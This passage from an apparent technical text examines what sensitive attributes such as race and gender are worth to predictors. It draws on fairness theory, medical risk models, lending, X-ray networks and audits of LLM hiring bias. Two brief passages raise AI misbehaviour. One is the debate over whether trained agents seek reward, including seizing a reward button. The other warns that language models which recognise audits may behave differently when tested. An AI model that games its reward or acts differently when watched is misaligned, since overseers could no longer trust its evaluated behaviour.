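The paper gives 0.01 for a man who failed, but the probabilities it states imply 0.05. Without gender as an input, the predictor introduces a gap of about 0.04 between groups whose outcomes are the same, and adding gender removes that gap. Adding gender reduces the expected squared error by only about 0.0009, roughly 1% of the total, so a developer who looked only at the loss might see little reason to include it.

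Equalizing the averages leaves some women worse off. Those who passed the initial test receive a slightly lower prediction once gender is an input to the predictor, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that these women may consider this unfair. The predictor is still counterfactually unfair. A woman with low aptitude who failed the initial test receives a prediction of 0.136, but would have received 0.050 as a man. Before gender was an input, changing a woman's gender would have changed her prediction only if it also changed her test result.

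Equal averages are also a weaker condition than demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in each group. Researchers disagree about how closely demographic parity is related to counterfactual fairness, as the titles of two papers show: *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

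The benefit of adding the attribute depends on the outcomes being fair. In another of the paper's examples, human reviewers score applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. Applicants with either degree deserve a 5, but the reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four-fifths of the mathematicians are men, and four-fifths of the statisticians are women. A model that learns to predict the scores from the degree alone therefore uses it as a proxy for gender, giving mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men's and women's average predictions is 0.72, smaller than the gap of 2 in the reviewers' scores. If the developer adds gender, the model stops penalizing statisticians but gives every man a 6 and every woman a 4, reproducing all of the reviewers' bias without introducing any new disparity.

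The result also fails when a threshold turns predictions into decisions. In the hiring example, an employer who accepts everyone with a predicted probability above 0.5 would accept every mathematician and reject every statistician. Accepting each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction would keep the averages equal to the pass rates, but few employers would want to choose by lottery. The problem does not arise when the decision is itself a number, such as an insurance payout.

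### Can race and gender be causes?

Response incentives and counterfactual fairness both depend on what would happen if a person's race or gender were different and their random inputs were the same. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that this counterfactual has a clear meaning.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) focus on modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without disturbing the others. Pearl's diagram of the Berkeley case has arrows from sex to department choice and from both to admission. Modularity allows an analyst to imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department and compare admissions if all applicants were male with admissions if all were female. The difference is supposed to be the direct effect of sex.

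A causal diagram with a link from sex to field treats sex as a trait that a person has first and that then has social consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. For example, if part of being a woman in some society is being expected to enter certain fields, then an analyst who cuts the link between sex and field while holding sex fixed is no longer describing the same status. They would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of the features that constitute a social group, and ask how the group's meaning would change if those features changed.

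Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, call on researchers to state the assumptions and choices behind their counterfactuals. The grade-prediction example depended on such a choice. It gave each student one number that determined their school in either group, so two-thirds of group B's students at the weak school would have attended the strong one as members of group A. If each student instead has two unrelated numbers, one for each group, the share rises to 80%. Both versions fit the same enrolment figures, and records of which students attended which school can't establish which is right.

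If the objection succeeds, the theorem connecting response incentives to counterfactual fairness is still valid mathematics, but it is unclear what either term means when applied to race. The objection does not affect value of information, which depends only on probabilities. Value of information compares a predictor that receives a variable with one that does not, so nobody's race has to change. Everitt and colleagues show the contrast with response incentives using two diagrams that have the same probabilities but opposite arrows between two variables. In the grade example, one could reverse the arrow from race to high school and keep all the enrolment figures. Race would still be worth 4 to a predictor that does not receive the high school and nothing to one that does. But the response incentive on race would disappear, because no directed path would lead from race to the prediction.

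Introduced total variation also compares averages, so it doesn't require a causal interpretation either. Ashurst and colleagues say that their results about it would also apply to ordinary probabilistic networks, but their measure of effects along particular paths would not.

The causal question could instead be about changing only the entry for sex or race on the application form, which is a clear enough intervention. But changing the entry for race would not affect the grade predictor that receives only gender and high school, even though that predictor gives group B lower grades on average. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also think that most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers send employers applications that differ in such details, rest on the same mistaken view of what a group is.

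Value of information is calculated from whatever categories were recorded, so the question about the nature of groups remains relevant. If a university divided its two racial categories into finer ones, the measured value of race could rise but not fall, since a predictor can always ignore the finer distinctions.

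## How much a sensitive attribute is worth in real data

If a diagram does not rule out value of information for race, estimating the size of that value requires data. Researchers have done this mainly in medicine, where many risk calculators have used race and analysts can measure the benefits and drawbacks of treatment on a single scale. For several common diseases, they found that including race changes many predictions but few decisions.

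### Estimating the value

An analyst trains two models by the same method, one that receives the attribute $A$ along with the other inputs $Z$ and one that receives only $Z$. The analyst then works out the best decision for each person under each model, and scores both sets of decisions on people whose records neither model saw in training. If $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the two decision rules and $U(d, y)$ is the utility of decision $d$ when the outcome is $y$, the estimate from $n$ people is

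$$\widehat{\mathrm{VoI}}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[U\big(d_1(z_i,a_i),\,y_i\big) - U\big(d_0(z_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

Many studies evaluate only a model's predictions. They often report the AUC, which is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random person who develops a disease than for a random person who doesn't. For example, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports an AUC of 0.682 for a model with race and ethnicity and 0.677 for one without.

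Among Black women, the AUC was 0.653 with race and 0.656 without it, but this doesn't show that race was useless for predicting their risk. If including race doubled every Black woman's predicted risk, their ranking relative to each other and the AUC within the group would stay the same, but many could cross a threshold for treatment.

An estimate of the value of information can be negative, even though the true value cannot, because an extra input gives a model more opportunity to fit chance patterns in its training data. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race and ethnicity at a 5% risk threshold. Adding them improved decisions for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but the model without them did better for White and Black patients. Race was still informative,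 since among patients whom the model without them classed as low-risk, cancer returned in 4.4% of Black patients and 1.2% of White patients. The larger model did not turn that information into better decisions for Black patients.

The data may also leave out the people who matter most. A lender sees defaults only on the loans it approved, so its records contain little information about whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

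Any estimate of a sensitive attribute's worth also depends on the other inputs. *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, discusses whether doctors should use different cutoffs to diagnose anaemia in different racial groups. Some analyses no longer found significant racial differences after accounting for socioeconomic status and diet.

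### Why importance scores give different answers

Developers often measure an input's importance in other ways. Permutation importance is how much worse a trained model's predictions become when the developer shuffles one input's values among the people in the data. A Shapley value is the average improvement from adding an input, taken over every order in which a developer could add the inputs.

In the grade-prediction example, high school alone reduces squared error by 24, race alone by 4, and both together by 24. The three measures for the best predictor that receives both are as follows.

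| Input | Value given the other input | Permutation importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 20 | 48 | 22 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shuffling high school lowers performance by 48 because the model still uses the shuffled values as if they were informative. A model retrained without high school would use race instead and lose only 20. The Shapley value of race is positive only because it averages the 4 that race adds when it is included first with the 0 it adds when it is included after high school.

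Permutation importance is better suited to finding out what a particular trained model relies on. Common software for Shapley values also usually explains one trained model's predictions without fitting new models, so its scores don't estimate what access to an input is worth.

### Heart disease and cancer

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct estimates in medicine in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They examined statins for cardiovascular disease, preventive drugs for breast cancer and CT screening for lung cancer. For each, they calculated what a clinically recommended model that uses race and ethnicity would predict without that information.

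Treating someone who has the disease, or would develop it, brings a benefit of 1, and treating anyone costs $c$. For a patient with risk $r$, the expected utility of treatment is therefore

$$r(1-c) - (1-r)c = r - c.$$

Treatment is worthwhile if $r$ is above the cost $c$, so $c$ equals the risk threshold $t$ at which doctors start to recommend treatment. For statins, this threshold was 7.5%.

To get a risk estimate without race, Coots and colleagues averaged the model's estimates for the different groups, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other risk factors. If $r$ is the estimate with race, then

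$$\mathrm{VoI}(\text{race}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|r - t| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{race changes the decision}\}\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise. Suppose race raises a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 15%. The patient should take statins either way, so the information has no value. If it raises another patient's risk from 7% to 8%, the decision changes, but the gain is only 0.005 because the patient is close to the point where treatment and no treatment are equally good.

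| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| People with the same recommendation either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

For cardiovascular disease, race changes the recommendation for about 200 people in 10,000. Their combined gain is 2.0, or about 0.01 each, so their risks are on average only about one percentage point from the threshold. The largest gain for any racial or ethnic group is 17 per 10,000. Asian people gain most for breast cancer, Black people for cardiovascular disease and Hispanic people for lung cancer.

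Leaving out race changed the predictions a good deal. The models underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. The team's earlier paper, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), also found large gains in accuracy but modest gains from better decisions.

These figures assume that the risk estimates with race are correct. Under that assumption, using race cannot make a decision worse, so the study measures how much race could help and does not test whether it helps. The data for cardiovascular disease and breast cancer came from a cross-sectional national health survey, which could not show who later fell ill. A rough calculation from the statin figures suggests that, even with follow-up, it would take about 140,000 patients to distinguish a gain of 2 per 10,000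 from zero.

Coots and colleagues also could not retrain the models without race. Developers who remove race and retrain often add other inputs that are correlated with it, which would probably reduce the value of race itself.

### When treatment is scarce

The gains are small only if doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. Suppose there is only one course of statins for two patients, whose risks are 11% and 14% with race taken into account. Without race, both appear to have a risk of 12.5%. Picking one at random gives an expected benefit of 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, while picking the patient at higher risk gives 0.065. If there were enough statins for both, race would be worth nothing, because both should be treated either way.

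Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only people with an estimated cardiovascular risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Using race would then increase the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533. The average gain across the whole population would be smaller, because some members of other groups would lose treatment that would have helped them.

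The models in the study are meant to help patients choose their own treatment, so this case was hypothetical. But rationing is common in medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states developed algorithms that used race as a factor in allocating scarce treatments.

### Predicting mortgage default

US law prohibits lenders from using race in credit decisions, but the inputs they can use may carry some of the same information. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. They distinguished two reasons why switching to machine learning could affect racial groups differently.

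A more flexible model can change a racial group's average predicted default risk in two ways. The first is flexibility itself. Suppose default becomes much more likely at very low incomes, but the traditional model fits a straight line. A more flexible model will raise the predicted risk for everyone with a very low income. If one racial group has more people in that range, its average predicted risk will rise, even if race adds nothing to a prediction that already uses income. The second is triangulation, in which the model infers race from a combination of permitted inputs, and this helps it predict default.

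Adding race to the inputs only partly distinguishes between these explanations. If it barely improves the predictions, race may be irrelevant to default once the permitted inputs are known, or those inputs may already reveal the applicant's race. An analyst can check whether they reveal race by trying to predict it from them.

Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the credit market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates, which they attributed mainly to the flexibility of machine learning. If so, hiding race more thoroughly from the machine-learning model would remove little of the difference.

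Knowing an applicant's race could also help a lender decide how much weight to give a credit score. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Giving the noisier scores less weight would move predictions towards the group's average, but it would not show which members of the group were most likely to repay. The lender would need better data on individuals for that.

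### A health algorithm trained to predict cost

US health systems use risk scores to select patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that produced such scores without taking race as an input.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at that percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They simulated replacing healthier White patients above a cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This would have raised the Black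 share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active illnesses than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending at a given level of illness to unequal access to care.

How much race would improve the predictions also depended on the target. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so adding race could have improved the cost predictions only slightly, but it would have helped predict illness. If 18% of patients at the 97th percentile were Black, the same share as in the program, knowing race would reduce the squared error in the predicted number of conditions by about 0.18 × 0.82 × 1² = 0.15. A developer who checked only whether race improved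 the cost predictions would have missed the problem.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers then worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

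### When an informative input makes a model worse

Changing a model's inputs without correcting its target can be harmful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. Suppose police detect 20% of offences in one neighbourhood and 40% in another. If one person from each was arrested four times last year, the first probably committed about 20 offences and the second about 10.

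Suppose that next year each person's offending moves halfway towards an average of 10 offences. The first person will commit 15 offences and be arrested three times, while the second will commit 10 and be arrested four times. Knowing the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests, but it makes the second person look more dangerous even though the first will commit more crimes. A model without the neighbourhood would at least treat them the same.

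Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $Y'$ the substitute used in training. Write $\hat{Y}_0 = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid Z]$ for the best prediction of the substitute without an attribute $A$, and $\hat{Y}_1 = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid Z, A]$ for the best prediction with it. Expanding the squares shows how adding $A$ changes the error on the true outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Y}_1 - Y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Y}_0 - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_1 \mid Z) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_1, Y \mid Z)\big].$$

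If the target is correct, the covariance equals the variance and the error falls by the usual value of information under squared error. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding $A$ cannot reduce the error, and increases it whenever $A$ changes the predictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this second case. The formula also shows that $A$ can do harm when the covariance is positive but on average less than half the variance.

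The result that free information cannot hurt still holds here, because it applies to the quantity the model maximizes, and the model does get better at predicting arrests, as it was trained to do. Similarly, if a hospital spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same medical records, adding race to a cost model would lower Black patients' scores and make the predictions more accurate, even if the Black patients were sicker.

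Developers often can't check whether they are in this situation. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, including whether police arrested them again. No record showed all the crimes these people later committed, so the researchers had to simulate them under different assumptions about how neighbourhood affects crime.

### The dispute over race as an input

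The economist Charles Manski applies the case for free information to medicine. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he argues that a doctor who wants the best outcome for a patient should treat race like any other characteristic that helps predict disease. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four objections that he and his co-authors have disputed: that race is a social concept, not a biological one; that nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness; that using race may worsen health inequities; and that many people find it offensive.

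Manski answers the causal objection by noting that a prediction can be accurate without identifying a cause. The same reply applies to the objection that race is social. He adds that race might become irrelevant if doctors knew a patient's DNA and environment. His argument is persuasive when the records measure the disease itself. When they measure something else, such as spending or diagnosis, a developer needs to know why the groups differ before deciding whether race will help. Coots and colleagues warn that using race could make errors worse if a group appears to have more disease only because of differences in how doctors diagnose it.

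Using race in a model may reduce inequities or worsen them. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, found that removing race from a lung-screening model substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. However, they assumed that the original model was accurate for everyone when they estimated the benefits of screening. For kidney disease, an equation without race has largely replaced the older ones, partly because of concern that using race might give Black patients lower priority for transplants.

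The American Heart Association has also released equations that predict cardiovascular risk without using race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports the change describes having to answer the risk calculator's question, "Black, White, or other?", after a long appointment, either by guessing or by asking the patient.

Manski accepts that patients may dislike the use of race, but thinks they may still agree to it if the health benefits are large enough. In the statin estimates, a gain of 2 per 10,000 is one five-thousandth of the benefit of treating a person who needs it. If distrust or stigma from using race harmed the average patient by more than that, leaving race out would be better. But a small average gain can still matter, because across 100 million people it would equal the benefit of treating 20,000 people who need it.

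The purpose of the prediction matters too. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical prediction with almost the same title as the mortgage study, distinguishes decisions where everyone wants the same result from those where the best choice varies from person to person. Every loan applicant wants approval and everyone waiting for a donor organ wants one, but a patient considering statins wants them only if they are likely to help. The article argues that much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from wrongly treating decisions of the second kind as if everyone wanted the same result.

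Deciding whether to use race is awkward because it is worth most when treatment is scarce, which is also when moving one person up the list moves another down. In lending, including race in a model might make its predictions from credit scores more accurate and avoid some of the disparities that training can introduce. But much of the gain from better predictions would go to the lender, and applicants from a group with more defaults could pay higher rates even if they would have repaid their own loans.

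## What trained models do with valuable inputs

Race could improve a lender's predictions even if the lender's model makes no use of it, because training doesn't always produce an optimal policy.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the idea that agents trained with policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, will come to want reward. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high numbers more likely in similar situations. This procedure doesn't require the agent to care about the number. The argument therefore challenges one reason to expect near-optimal behaviour from trained agents.

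Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations behind that behaviour, such as recognizing rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward. But if thoughts about the button have never guided its actions, training has never strengthened them, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button.

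Although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it doesn't favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He also points out that evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making them pursue it.

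Some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to realistic agents. The proofs assume that an agent explores much more thoroughly than it safely could in the real world, where trying every action at least once would quickly destroy it.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he expects that, once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, would then favour the first approach over time. He thinks incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replies that other features of training, such as a penalty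 on complicated solutions, can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

The dispute is mostly about motives, which matter little for value of information. A robot that seeks red objects and a robot that seeks the reward for reaching them both need to see where the red objects are. Incentive analysis only requires the agent to perform nearly as well as possible in training. Turner's point about exploration is the more serious challenge, because an agent that has explored too little may be far from optimal.

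### How close to optimal is close enough

The definition of value of information gives an exact answer. A policy $\pi$ that ignores an observation $X$ is also available to an agent without $X$, so it cannot beat the best policy for that agent:

$$V^{\pi} \;\leq\; V^*(M_{X \not\to D}) \;=\; V^*(M_{X \to D}) - \mathrm{VoI}(X).$$

A policy that ignores $X$ therefore has expected utility at least $\mathrm{VoI}(X)$ below the optimum, so any policy closer to the optimum than that must use $X$. In the earlier example where an attribute was worth 0.024 nats under log loss, a model within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible loss must be using the attribute. A model 0.05 nats away may or may not be using it.

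This makes the case for stronger optimization precise. As training brings a model closer to the optimum, it must use the most valuable inputs, and then the less valuable ones. The inequality is of little use for an attribute worth as little as race was for statin decisions, because an ordinary model's other errors could easily reduce performance by more than that. It also applies only to the population on which the analyst measures performance, and nobody knows the lowest achievable error for a task such as reading chest X-rays. Finding out which inputs a particular model uses therefore requires an experiment.

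### Encoding and use

Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a trained network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the attribute. To show that the network uses the attribute, they have to change the attribute's signal in the input or the activations and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a network summarizes each X-ray as two numbers. The first tracks fluid around the lungs, the second tracks the patient's sex, and the network's diagnosis depends only on the first. A probe can read the patient's sex perfectly from the second number, but changing that number never changes the diagnosis.

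A network can also encode an attribute that its training did not reward it for learning. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes work by Glocker and colleagues in which networks that diagnose a single disease from chest X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Training on photographs does not reward recognizing the race of X-ray patients, so general-purpose image features must capture it anyway.

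### Recognizing race from scans

The concern about race in medical images grew out of *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

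Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for how models predict a patient's race from medical images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. The image models also worked on severely degraded images. Their AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and above chance at 4 × 4, and they usually performed almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole.

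Some kinds of scan reveal race less clearly. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately but were less accurate for race and did not transfer well between institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were inferring race from other differences between the groups of patients.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, so their results show that information about race is available to a diagnostic model, but not that the model uses it. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same distinction for pathology slides, where researchers should test whether models use the demographics that can be predicted.

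### Demographic shortcuts and error rates

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between encoding a demographic attribute and making unequal errors across groups. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnostic task, the attribute, the training algorithm and its settings. They then probed each network for the attribute and compared how often it wrongly cleared sick patients in different groups.

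The largest gaps were between age groups, at about 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in identifying X-rays with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

Yang and colleagues conclude that diagnostic models use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlations between encoding and the fairness gap are suggestive, but they come from comparing networks trained in different ways. A training setting could strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without one causing the other.

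Unequal error rates between racial groups are also weak evidence that a model uses race. Suppose a model flags every patient who scores above 50. Healthy patients' scores are spread evenly from 20 to 60 in one group and from 30 to 70 in another, and sick patients in the second group also score 10 points higher than those in the first. The model ranks patients equally well within each group, but it flags 25% of healthy patients in the first and 50% in the second. The model might be responding to race, or the groups might differ in age or general health.

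In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital, but false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. At the median, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 more at the second. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained the image-processing network on racially balanced data, and even when they left its weights random and trained only the final classifier. Large gaps in error rates therefore don't require a network that has learned to pick out race.

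### Removing the signal from X-ray models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested encoding and dependence separately. They took six pretrained networks' activations for X-rays from the Boston hospital and subtracted the part that varied linearly with a given attribute. They then retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder and measured how far its AUC fell, averaged over ten X-ray findings.

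| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to read from the activations, but removing it did the most damage. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was statistically associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in the damage from removing it. For the attributes with two values, how strongly the attribute was encoded explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation. This is roughly what value of information predicts, since an attribute helps a classifier to the extent that it adds new information about the target, regardless of how easy it is to detect.

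Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, the fall in performance roughly estimates how much the attribute's linear signal was worth, not how much the original classifier relied on it. They also used frozen networks, whereas hospitals often use networks fine-tuned for the task.

Removing race only reduced the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects differences in the groups' X-rays and diagnoses. Some of it may be chance, because the best and worst of four groups will differ in any finite sample. Lotfinia and colleagues, using X-rays from the same hospital, found a median gap of 0.060 in their models, when chance alone would produce 0.046.

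*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that a leading chest X-ray model encoded race better than radiologists could judge it, and had larger disparities between groups than the radiologists did. Kim and colleagues, who identify the model as CheXzero, found that removing race from its activations lowered AUC by only 0.0013. There is some evidence of demographic shortcuts in other models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) had earlier compared the image regions that mattered for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans with those that mattered for predicting sex or race, and concluded that the diagnostic models exploited both attributes.

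### Changing the name on a résumé

It is easier to test whether a model uses an input when the input is text, because a researcher can change an applicant's name and leave the rest of the résumé alone. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this with real résumés from information-technology workers in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models whether to interview each applicant, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

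With a simple prompt, the models treated the two versions of a résumé almost identically. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture widened the difference. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text did not remove the gap.

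Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the gap. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

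Karvonen and Marks also removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, in some résumés and Georgetown or Emory in otherwise identical ones. Models again favoured the applicants whose affiliation suggested that they were Black. A college also signals prestige, so this test alone cannot show that the models were responding to race.

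These experiments show that the models use an input, but not that the input has value. Developers trained the models to predict text and then to give answers that people rated highly, not to pick employees who would do well. Without a known utility, we can't say what an applicant's name should be worth in a hiring prompt, so neither the existence nor the direction of the gap tests the theorems directly.

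Later audits agree more on the direction of the gaps than on their size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of résumés, with 24,024 pairs per model for race. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured names associated with White applicants, and gaps in the other direction ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. For gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models released since 2024 favoured women by up to 5.80 points or showed no gap.

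The direction of the bias also depends on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for the women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues in which models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. In another audit, by Wilson and Caliskan, systems that matched résumés to jobs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons.

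*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the format of an audit could explain such disagreements. An earlier benchmark found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. Minority applicants' advantage in ratings was about half as large as in the benchmark. For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the benchmark's.

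*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The models also nearly always identified an obvious audit as one. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could look fairer in an audit than in a real hiring system, so these null results don't establish what happens in practice.

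### Simple cues and useless ones

Networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even when the complicated ones are more reliable. This simplicity bias can make a network ignore a valuable input.

Suppose half the X-rays in a training set show a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so 90% of those X-rays also show a drain, and none of the others do. A network that detects only drains will be right 95% of the time. The edge of the collapsed lung would identify every case, but it is faint, while the drain is easy to see. Once the network has learned to detect drains, only the 5% of X-rays it still misclassifies train it to use the edge. If training stops there, the network does not use an input that would raise its accuracy by 5 percentage points. It would then miss every collapsed lung in patients not yet treated.

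*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* gives several real examples of shortcuts, including chest drains, surgeons' marks on photographs of skin, and backgrounds in photographs of birds. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. It also describes models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in X-rays but could exploit unrelated differences between the images.

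Most shortcuts are consistent with the theory of incentives. If the lung's edge is sometimes too faint to see, the drain has value in the training data, and an optimal policy for those data will use it. The designers failed to notice what they were rewarding. A shortcut departs from the optimum only when it displaces a better input, as in the example above.

Models can also respond to inputs with no value. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic effect they measured. If the order is random, it carries no information about who is better qualified. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) reports a test of 22 models on pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that differences between the CVs could not explain a preference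 for either gender.

Favouring the first applicant lowers performance only if it sometimes leads the model to choose a weaker applicant over a better one. An audit that uses equally good applicants can show that position influences the model, but not how much that influence worsens an employer's hiring decisions.

### What remains after removal

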